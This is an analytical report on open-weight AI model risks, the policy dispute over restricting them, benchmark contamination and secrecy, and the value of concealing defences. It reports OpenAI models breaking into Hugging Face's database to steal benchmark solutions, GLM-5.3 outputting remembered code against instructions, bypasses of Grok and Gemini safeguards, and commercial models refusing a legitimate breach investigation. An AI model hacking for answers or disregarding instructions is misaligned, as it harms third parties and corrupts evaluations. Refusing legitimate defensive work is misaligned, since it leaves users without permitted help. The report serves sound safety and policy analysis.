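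Open-weight models have since become far more capable. The chairmen of two US House committees reported in November 2026 that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes this finding to an American AI developer, which rated the model close in capability to Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A model that strong would fail a comparison with o3, but it could still pass a comparison with other open models once a rival had published something similar.

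Some developers now reduce dangerous abilities or withhold the weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models before release, and that Alibaba introduced its newest flagship without publishing the weights. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, so the companies may have been anticipating the law. Reducing an ability should protect better than training a model to refuse, if an attacker cannot easily train the ability back. A test like OpenAI's would show how easily an attacker could do so.

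### How far behind open-weight models are

Some people who worry about open-weight models are reassured that these models trail the best closed ones. People usually measure the lag in months, counting from when a closed model first performed as well as the best open model does now.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute compared closed models with two Chinese open-weight ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyberattack and related skills. One test has 70 tasks, ranging from work that needs no technical training to problems for experts. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a Claude model from February on this test. The research group Epoch AI measures general capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026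 was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Source | Period | Abilities | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |

AISI's two figures suggest that the gap in cyber skills has narrowed. AISI counts from the release dates of closed models, so the lag behind models that companies have built but not yet released is probably longer.

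Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a lag of about six months makes open-weight models less threatening, because the companies ahead would see a danger first and have time to warn people and prepare. The argument depends on what defenders can do in that time. A company can install a patch within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than six months. Even in computer security, Anthropic's models were finding flaws much faster than anyone repaired them. Attackers could download a comparable model five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

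### The dispute over restrictions

The lag became a political issue in July 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered acting against open-source models, including possible sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research. Technology companies responded with a joint letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. CBS News reported more than 70 signatories, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which carries the full text, listed more than 270 by 3 August.

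Most of the letter is about economics. The companies argue that open weights keep prices down, prevent customers from depending on one supplier, and let small firms and universities build on advanced models without training their own. On security, they concede that nobody can control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they point out that closed models can also fail or be broken into, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argue that because attackers already use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability.

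The signatories also repeat the claim that transparency made open-source software more secure and may do the same for AI. The four differences weaken that claim considerably. They matter less to the argument about defenders, which requires only that defenders can run a capable model when they need one, not that anyone can find flaws by reading the weights.

Hugging Face, one of the signatories, had just been in that position. After AI agents broke into its systems that month, the company tried to use language models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial models blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2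 on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally take days, without sending any stolen passwords to an outside company.

This is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct legitimate defence, and that a downloadable model can avoid the problem. But it is only one incident, and Hugging Face itself said it was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The company that made the downloadable model also made the one that alarmed the House chairmen. CrowdStrike, another signatory, sells protection against hackers. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, told a conference in November that anyone could now obtain frontier capability "with no guardrails", according to Stokel-Walker.

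Another argument for openness is that restrictions would move the danger elsewhere. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) notes that only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the processors that AI needs, and that the United States and China have nearly as many of these centres as all other countries together. Most governments cannot train a leading model, so downloading one is among the few ways to have AI under their own control. If Western governments restricted open weights without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to obtain models through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers beyond the reach of Western regulators. Regulators would then know less about how people use AI.

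Gomes's evidence for this is indirect. It includes a smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns model weights. Leaked weights are easier to smuggle than chips, but there is much less to smuggle if the developer never publishes them. Gomes also notes, correctly, that customers can weaken a closed model's safeguards if its developer lets them fine-tune it, but the developer can watch for this and close their accounts.

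Gomes would put controls into the chips instead of restricting weights, using some of the same technology as attested training. Chips could log training runs or limit the computing available to anyone who did not identify their work. An international body would oversee the system, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear material. Gomes acknowledges that older chips lack such features and that surveillance is a problem. Small models are also difficult to control because they already run on ordinary laptops.

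Two Republican House chairmen object to US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, mainly because of where the models come from. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they examined Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, all of which used such models. The chairmen compared the models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They think a model would be harder to remove, because people can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

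Lawmakers recommend banning Chinese models from US federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they also want a national programme to develop American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training.

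The chairmen's warning about dependence has some support. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that newer licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and Alibaba's decision to withhold its flagship shows that the supply of free models can stop. But nobody can take back a model a company has already downloaded. Foreign customers of closed American models have less protection, as they learned when the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

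The proposed bans would do much less to prevent attacks. The chairmen cite break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. A rule for federal agencies and contractors would not have stopped the attacker. Anthropic made the same point in July about proposals to stop American businesses from using Chinese models, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

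Anthropic had not signed the companies' letter, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated one and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, whether or not it publishes the weights. To prevent that, he recommends tighter controls on chips and action against companies that copy American models on an industrial scale. To address misuse, he wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release.

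Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that wide access helps defenders. His example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years. The signatories' argument is about cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Both could be right, and if so, sensible policy would depend on what a model can do, not on whether its weights are open.

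The companies want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before any harm has occurred. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when a developer can withdraw or repair the product, which it cannot do with published weights. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if tests delayed its open competitors, though the same rule would apply to its own releases. Amodei concedes that the tests would have to be global to work, and hopes that China would agree to them because it is also vulnerable to biological weapons.

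Antirez, the programmer who created the database Redis, replied that open weights are the mildest of the risks from AI. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading company while it tests a new model. The intrusion at Hugging Face fits this prediction, since OpenAI's own agents were responsible. Tests before public release would come too late to prevent such an accident, but they would still help against deliberate misuse, where the danger begins once outsiders have the model.

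## Benchmarks and leaderboards

The mandatory tests that Amodei wants would need tasks and a scoring rule that developers and governments accept, and a benchmark provides both. Its makers can publish the questions, the correct answers, and a ranking of models by score, usually called a leaderboard. Some leaderboards rank models by capability, such as how many software flaws each can exploit, and others by how often a model refuses harmful requests. Outsiders need the questions and answers to judge the test's quality, but the ranking is enough for someone who only wants to choose a model.

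### Choosing a model from a ranking

Buyers want different things from a refusal ranking. A bank buying an assistant for its staff will usually prefer a model that reliably refuses harmful requests. A security firm may prefer one that refuses less, because its legitimate work looks like an attack, as Hugging Face's investigators found when commercial models blocked them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) therefore includes a separate measure of how often models refuse legitimate security questions. The paper's main purpose is to supply evidence under the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, and it gives nine models overall grades from B+ down to F+. A regulator can use these grades to decide which developer to question first.

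An attacker wants a capable model that rarely refuses, and so has to consider rankings of both capability and refusals. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 898 known flaws in real software and counted how many each agent could turn into a working attack. They tested the commercial models with the companies' filters switched off. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 flaws, and GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from Z.ai, succeeded on four. When they switched OpenAI's usual filters back on and gave GPT-5.5 ordinary instructions, the filters blocked every attempt. An attacker who chose GPT-5.5 for its score but could not get past the filters would have done worse than one who chose GLM-5.1.

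The score without filters is still the right one for estimating what vetted customers, or thieves who stole the weights, could do with the model. Wang and colleagues warn that a higher score on their benchmark reflects stronger attack ability or greater risk, and does not necessarily mean that a model is better or safer.

The claim that attackers consult rankings is only an inference. A refusal ranking probably helps them little, since they can test whether a model refuses with a few requests. Capability is more expensive to measure, and a published ranking spares an attacker that expense. At the average costs per task that Wang and colleagues give, one run of their whole benchmark cost about $31,000 for GPT-5.5 and $5,700 for GLM-5.1.

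Developers also advertise their models' capabilities themselves. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks. The warning gave some notice to defenders, but also to anyone looking for such a model.

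### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

In 2026 the non-profit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks covered cyberattacks and dual-use biology, which could help develop either medicines or weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the other two in capability and refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

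The Next Web does not give the number of tasks, which matters for interpreting "none". If a model refuses none of ten tasks, its true refusal rate on tasks of that kind could plausibly be as high as 26%. If it refuses none of 300, the rate is probably below 1%.

Other evaluators broadly support the finding on capability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 had also matched on AISI's test. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts GLM-5.2 in a similar range but calls it less reliable. The model made some progress on Irregular's open-ended research problems but solved none of them.

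The evidence on refusals is more mixed. Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, and the model also refused nothing. But Wang and colleagues recorded 23 refusals from the older GLM-5.1, compared with 36 from GPT-5.4 with its filters off. Refusal rates depend on the tasks and the model version, so buyers and regulators should not treat one evaluator's figure as a fixed property of a company's models.

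Claude's unfinished test is good news for the public, but it leaves a gap in the comparison. Outsiders cannot measure a model's capability if it will not attempt the task, and readers can easily mistake a missing score for a score of zero. Wang and colleagues could test Claude Opus 4.7 under an Anthropic programme that lifts some restrictions for approved researchers. Opus 4.7 exploited seven flaws, fewer than the 15 exploited by the older Opus 4.6, often because it decided early that a flaw could not be exploited and stopped. Evaluators without such approval will find the models with the strictest safeguards the hardest to check.

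GLM-5.2's lack of refusals matters most to attackers with little skill. Skilled attackers can remove the refusals from any open-weight model, so they would care mainly about a model's capability score. Refusals in closed models can also be bypassed. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, the non-profit that had altered the 21 open-weight models, also found hundreds of generally applicable ways to bypass the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

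Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 in its own defence, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos thought this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its defences. A table of refusal rates cannot settle this disagreement, which is about how fast defenders can adapt.

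### Contamination

A model trained on a benchmark's questions or answers may pass because it has memorized them, a problem researchers call contamination. In February 2026, contamination led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified, then a standard test of programming ability.

The original SWE-bench, published in 2023, consists of real problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the old code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fixed program passes automatic tests that the model has not seen. Many of the problems turned out to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

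OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many unfair problems had survived that review. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name or checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked it would score about 84% on the full set. The best model had already reached 80.9%, which left little room for further improvement without such knowledge.

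Some models had prior knowledge of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included a detail from the project's release notes that was needed to pass. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem. GPT-5 was given the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much in the clearest cases. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

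This is strong evidence that the models had seen the material, though weaker evidence of how inaccurate their scores were. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but did not estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

Contamination misleads anyone who relies on the ranking, including attackers, who may choose a weaker model than they think. GLM-5.2 may be an example. Z.ai cited standard coding benchmarks and placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming benchmark that CAISI had created and no model had trained on. Contamination would explain the difference, though the benchmarks may also have measured different skills.

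Keeping the questions secret does not solve the problem if they come from public material. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which Irregular planted new flaws in open-source programs and had GLM-5.3 look for them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can look for what has changed, which is a different skill from recognising a flaw, and it can do this even if the test cuts off internet access. In other tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output remembered code, but it repeatedly did.

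OpenAI recommends password-protecting test data, adding marker text so that developers can filter the data out of training, and having experts write new questions in private. It also advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which, according to Tessl, has 1,865 tasks, some from public code and some from held-out or commercial code. But OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Publication exposed SWE-bench Verified to contamination, but it also allowed a company that did not create the original problems to check them one by one and find the bad ones.

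### Hidden test sets

Benchmark makers keep a hidden test set from the public so that nobody can train a model on its questions. MLCommons, a non-profit that runs industry benchmarks, uses one in AILuminate, which measures how well chatbots resist requests for harmful material. The benchmark's first full version, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, privacy and suicide, with 2,000 requests for each.

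MLCommons divided the 24,000 requests at random into two equal sets. Developers can ask for the practice set, and anyone can download a tenth of it. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and uses it for grading. Because the split was random, a model should score about the same on both sets, and a much better score on the practice set would suggest that the developer had trained the model on it. MLCommons also holds requests in reserve that it can swap into the official set.

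MLCommons grades a model by the percentage of its responses that are unsafe, meaning that they break MLCommons's rules. The top grade requires no more than 0.1% unsafe responses. The other grades depend on the ratio between the model's percentage and that of a reference system, which MLCommons derives from the two best-scoring small models with fairly open weights. The table shows the thresholds for 12,000 requests, assuming for illustration that 2% of the reference system's responses are unsafe.

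| Grade | Threshold | Unsafe responses out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

A model's relative grade can fall even if the model has not changed, because the reference system is likely to improve. Buyers who compare grades from different years need to know this.

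MLCommons also keeps much of its marking method secret. Several language models judge each response, and people check a small sample. Ghosh and colleagues do not disclose exactly which models they use or how they combine the judgments. If they did, a developer could run the same models on its chatbot's responses, block any they marked unsafe, and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe product.

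This secrecy makes AILuminate harder to game, but it also hides the judges, which are the part that most needs checking. Ghosh and colleagues say that mistakes by the judges are the largest source of error they have observed. They designed the judges to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so the judges wrongly mark many safe ones as unsafe. The same bias raises the reference system's score, which cancels out much of the effect on the grades, but outsiders have to take MLCommons's word for how much. Staff of Google, Meta and Nvidia, which all make models, helped develop the benchmark.

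A buyer could try to check a grade by running the 1,200 public requests and marking the responses some other way. A model with a 1% rate of unsafe responses would give about 12 of them, and one with a 2% rate about 24, which is enough to suspect a difference. If the requests are spread evenly over the 12 hazards, each hazard has only 100, and the same two models would give about one and two unsafe responses. The check is therefore useful for the overall grade but not for the grades on each hazard, which a children's charity or a law firm might care about most. Someone who obtains the whole practice set would have ten times as many requests to test with.

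An attacker can see from the hazard grades where a model is weak, but five broad grades reveal much less than exact percentages. Because the test requests are hidden, the attacker also cannot copy the ones that worked. A good grade is weak evidence that a model resists experts, because Ghosh and colleagues included requests from straightforward users and from users with a basic understanding of AI safety, but none that required expert skills. Each test was a single request and response, and the first version was only in English.

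### Benchmarks of hazardous knowledge

Publishing many of the questions in a refusal benchmark carries little danger, because the harm would come from the answers. But if a benchmark measures whether a model knows how to make a weapon, a complete answer key could itself be a set of instructions. Two well-known benchmarks reflect different approaches to this problem.

The Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and academic partners published WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, in 2024. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The developers chose knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge, or a component of it, and removed sensitive and export-controlled material. This allowed them to publish every question with its answer, but it also makes the test indirect, hence "Proxy" in the name. A model may pick the right answer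 from four options and still be unable to guide anyone through a laboratory procedure.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio and its partners introduced in 2025, comes closer to what a person in a laboratory would need. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical problems in virology experiments, and the model must pick every true statement from a list. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. SecureBio and its partners published the design and results but give the full question set only to organisations they approve.

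Anyone can rerun WMDP, and others have used it in ways its makers did not plan. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines WMDP's cybersecurity questions with questions from several other sources, and shuffles the answer options so that a model cannot score higher by favoring a certain position. Shuffling does not help if the model has memorized the answer itself, which is a real possibility for questions that have been public for more than two years.

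Publishing a test's questions also lets outsiders find faults in it. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave language models the answer options from WMDP's biology section without the questions. The models still picked the right answer for about a third of the questions, so those questions partly measured skill at guessing. The researchers removed them and used the remaining 868. Only organisations with access to the Virology Capabilities Test could check it in the same way.

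The restriction on the virology questions therefore hinders replication but does not prevent it. Anthropic and xAI have both reported results on the test, so readers can compare the companies if they trust both to have run it the same way. The stricter policy is easier to justify here than for AILuminate's judges, because leaked questions about laboratory problems could help someone do harm as well as spoil the test. WMDP's approach is better when a rough measure is enough, such as when checking whether removing dangerous material from the training data has had any effect.

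### Where the answers are kept

Until recently, the main threat to hidden benchmark answers was that somebody would publish them and a developer would train a model on them. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking the ExploitGym benchmark inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions and broke in to look for them. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyberattack tasks so that it could measure the most they could do.

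Benchmark makers and the companies that run their tests now have to assume that the model may try to steal the answers. A password on a download page was enough to keep answers out of training data, but it is weak protection against a model being tested on its ability to break into computers. The answers should be kept where the model cannot reach them, and the host needs security that can withstand the strongest model anyone will test. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its test and still suffered the break-in. A benchmark maker who stores valuable answers with an outside host exposes that host to a risk it may not know about.

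Another option is to store as few answers as possible. ExploitGym can recognise a successful attack by its effect on the target, without comparing it with a reference solution. Wang and colleagues do not have a complete solution for every task, which they say also helps to limit contamination. Without one, however, they cannot tell whether a task that every model fails is impossible or just too hard for those models. All their runs together solved 239 of the 898 tasks, so at least that many are possible, but nobody yet knows how many of the other 659 are.

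## What keeping a defence secret is worth

Like benchmark makers with their answers, developers have to decide how much to reveal about their safeguards. They can say nothing, announce that a safeguard exists, or explain how it works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, examine what AI developers could learn from computer security's long argument over this question. They accept that concealment gives some protection but, like Kerckhoffs, warn against relying on it.

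This is sound advice, but it doesn't tell a developer how much protection a particular secret provides. Researchers have measured that protection for one very small secret.

### One fact about an image classifier

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) examines what an attacker gains by learning whether a developer has trained a model to resist attack. It studies image classifiers, which name the object in a picture. The attacker wants to alter a picture slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, but cannot inspect the classifier and has only one try. The attacker therefore prepares the picture on a surrogate model. The developer can deploy a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker can use either kind as the surrogate.

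Fenaux and colleagues gathered 190 published classifiers and kept the 181 that worked with all nine of their chosen attacks. They used 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. The pictures came from two standard collections: CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in 1,000.

On average, attackers did better when their surrogate matched the target in being defended or undefended, though two of the weakest attacks were exceptions on ImageNet. Matching mattered far more against undefended targets, where an undefended surrogate raised the target's error rate by 49 points more than the best defended surrogate did on CIFAR-10, and by 25 points more on ImageNet. Against defended targets, even the least effective defended surrogate beat an undefended one, but only by about five points on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet.

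The table shows the results of one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet. Each figure is the percentage of altered pictures that the target got wrong.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Suppose first that the developer has to announce which kind of model it uses. The attacker will match the attack to that model, so the error rate will be 58.16% if the model is undefended and 36.41% if it is defended. The developer therefore chooses the defended model.

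A developer that can keep its choice secret has another option, which is to use the undefended model some of the time. Let *q* be the probability that it does so. The expected error rate then depends on the attacker's surrogate:

- Undefended surrogate: 58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 30.01 + 28.15*q*
- Defended surrogate: 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*) = 36.41 − 1.57*q*

The attacker will use whichever surrogate gives the higher error rate, so the developer wants to make the higher of the two as low as possible. The first expression rises with *q* and the second falls, so the best point is where they are equal, which gives 29.72*q* = 6.40, or *q* = 0.2153. The developer should use the undefended model 21.53% of the time, which makes the error rate 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

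Disclosure therefore costs the developer 36.41 − 36.07 = 0.34 percentage points, or about one extra error in every 300 attacked pictures.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated this calculation for all nine attacks on both collections. Disclosure left the developer worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, but not in the other seven. In those seven, the developer's best policy was to make the same choice every time, which an attacker could have predicted without being told.

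| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks for which disclosure had a cost | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Range of those costs, in points | 0.05 to 1.04 | 0.02 to 0.64 |
| Average of those costs, in points | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Cost if the attacker can also choose among the nine attacks | 0 | 0.18 |

The last row is the most realistic, because a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security even when the developer reveals only that it has defended its model. Their figures support this, but the loss of security is very small.

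Attackers could gain more from the study's general finding than from knowing whether a particular target is defended. Earlier researchers had tested these attacks only with undefended surrogates. If an attacker can choose among all nine attacks, learning from the study to consider defended surrogates too raises the expected error rate by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet. Defenders also needed to know this, because the earlier tests had made defended models look safer than they were.

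### Errors that no attacker caused

Classifiers also make mistakes on pictures that nobody has altered. On ImageNet, the undefended targets got 24.22% of such pictures wrong and the defended ones 28.34%, because training a model to resist attack tends to make it less accurate on ordinary pictures. The attackers' success figures include these errors, so subtracting them leaves only the errors that the attack added.

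| Attacker's surrogate | Added errors, undefended target | Added errors, defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33.94 | 1.67 |
| Defended | 10.62 | 8.07 |

The defended model now does better whichever surrogate the attacker uses. A developer that cared only about added errors would always use it, and would lose nothing by saying so publicly. The same subtraction eliminates the loss from disclosure in seven of the 11 cases where there was a loss, and reduces it to at most 0.27 points in the other four.

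In this study, secrecy is useful mainly because it lets a developer sometimes use its more accurate model without attackers taking advantage. This matters because a wrong label can do harm whether or not an attacker caused it. But the study provides little evidence that announcing a defence makes attacks more damaging.

### Publishing the odds

Fenaux and colleagues assumed that a transparent developer must announce a definite choice. It could instead publish the odds, saying that it uses the undefended model 21.53% of the time, and keep each draw secret. An attacker who knew the odds would calculate an expected error rate of 36.07% for both surrogates, so knowing the odds would not help the attacker choose between them.

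This is not peculiar to the example. It follows from the minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Let *p* be the probability that the attacker uses an undefended surrogate, and *E*(*p*, *q*) the expected error rate. The theorem states that

min over *q* of max over *p* of *E*(*p*, *q*) = max over *p* of min over *q* of *E*(*p*, *q*)

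On the left, the developer announces its odds and the attacker picks the best reply. On the right, the attacker announces odds and the developer replies. If neither side announces anything, the developer can hold the error rate down to the left-hand figure by playing the odds it would have announced, and the attacker can push it up to the right-hand figure in the same way. Since the two figures are equal, full secrecy must give the same error rate as published odds. Publishing the best odds would not raise the error rate in any of the 18 cases.

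Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that committing to odds is different from choosing at random and letting the opponent see the draw before replying. An attacker who saw each draw would match the attack to it every time. The error rate would be 58.16% on the 21.53% of occasions when the developer used the undefended model and 36.41% on the rest, for an average of 41.09%.

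| Developer's policy | What the attacker knows | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of both models | Nothing | 36.07% |
| Mix of both models | The odds | 36.07% |
| Always the defended model | The policy | 36.41% |
| Mix of both models | The odds and each draw | 41.09% |

Compared with always using the defended model, mixing gains 0.34 points if the draw stays secret and loses 4.68 if it leaks. Mixing is therefore worthwhile only if the attacker learns the draw less than about 7% of the time. A developer that is unsure it can keep the draw secret should always use the defended model and say that it does.

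The distinction between odds and draws fits Kerckhoffs's principle that only the key should need to be secret. The published odds are part of the design, and the draw is the key. It is a good key because the developer can easily replace it by drawing again. A trained refusal has no such key, but choosing randomly among several defences would provide one.

However, the developer has to keep repeating the draw. If it draws once and runs the chosen model for a year, attackers can identify the model by testing it and tell each other. Swire argued in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* that hidden defences work best against a first attack.

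Theugefulness of keeping a random choice of defence secret depends on how differently the defences fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has two filters, and that an attack succeeds 40% of the time against the filter it was prepared for and 10% of the time against the other. If the attacker knows which filter is running, the success rate is 40%. If the developer picks a filter at random for each request, the rate is 25%, even if the attacker knows that each is equally likely. Secrecy then lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points, far more than anything Fenaux and colleagues measured. If the same attacks beat both filters, secrecy doesn't help. Fenaux and colleagues expect that mixing defences that fail in different ways would help much more than mixing a defended model with an undefended one, but they did not test this.

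### When an announcement helps the defender

The minimax theorem covers only zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and many security conflicts are not zero-sum. The games in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) generally aren't either, but in one class of them the defender should play the same strategy whether it commits first or both sides move at once.

In such games, an announcement can even benefit the side that makes it. In Conitzer's example, two players each choose between two actions. The first player earns 1 if both choose at the same time, 2 by committing to one action in advance, and almost 2.5 by committing to choose at random with nearly even odds. Committing changes the second player's best reply to one that suits the first player better. A statement that didn't bind the first player would achieve nothing, because the second player would expect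 the first to go back on it.

Deterrence works in much the same way. A fraudster who believes that one company's model is well defended may try another company's instead. This saves the fraudster effort and spares the first company an attack, but it may leave the second company worse off. Deterrence depends on the fraudster's belief, so a developer that wants this benefit has a reason to let outsiders confirm its claims.

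The game that Fenaux and colleagues analysed has one target and an attacker who always attacks, so disclosing a defence cannot deter the attacker. In their game, a transparent developer can never do better than a secretive one. Their result therefore measures one possible harm of disclosure, but it cannot show whether disclosure does more harm than good.

### From image classifiers to language models

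The study also covers only image classifiers, gives each side only two choices, and assumes that the attacker learns one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Attackers of a chatbot can usually try more than once and read its replies, so a few requests would reveal that the developer has trained it to refuse. A secret that attackers can discover so easily is worth even less than 0.34 points.

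Knowing the details of a safeguard may help an attacker much more than knowing that it exists. Zingg and colleagues cite some evidence that attacks on a language model succeed more often when the attacker has access to its guardrails. They also say that researchers still need to measure how much risk each open component adds. Most of what companies publish about their safeguards is closer to revealing that they exist than to letting people examine them. For example, Anthropic's announcement that separate classifiers screen requests to Fable 5.2 lets attackers plan for the classifiers but doesn't give them a copy to practise on.

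Cryptographers publish their defences in full and benefit from it. NIST chooses encryption standards through open competitions, where every entrant must publish a complete description so that anyone can look for weaknesses. According to Hall and colleagues, companies now regard such public testing as essential before they use a new method widely, even when they keep the rest of a product's design secret.

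A developer could likewise publish a filter for language models, and outsiders would probably find faults in it. But a published filter usually has no secret key, so attackers can practise attacks on an exact copy. Choosing randomly among several filters could restore some secrecy, though the developer would have to build and maintain more than one good filter.

### Model cards that point to weak models

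Most customers learn about a model's safeguards from its documentation, if at all. Hall and colleagues would like that documentation to include a threat model that states which attacks the system should withstand, under what conditions, and which it does not protect against. Anyone who thought of a new threat could then check a short section to see whether the system covers it. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers have worked more on what their systems guarantee than on what they don't. Customers need to know which attacks a system does not protect against, but attackers can use the same information to decide how to attack it.

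The problem is most serious where the harm is worst, as with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In *Position*, a paper on preventing such images, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out that cards help well-intentioned people find well-protected models but also help offenders find vulnerable ones. They list this as one of 15 open problems.

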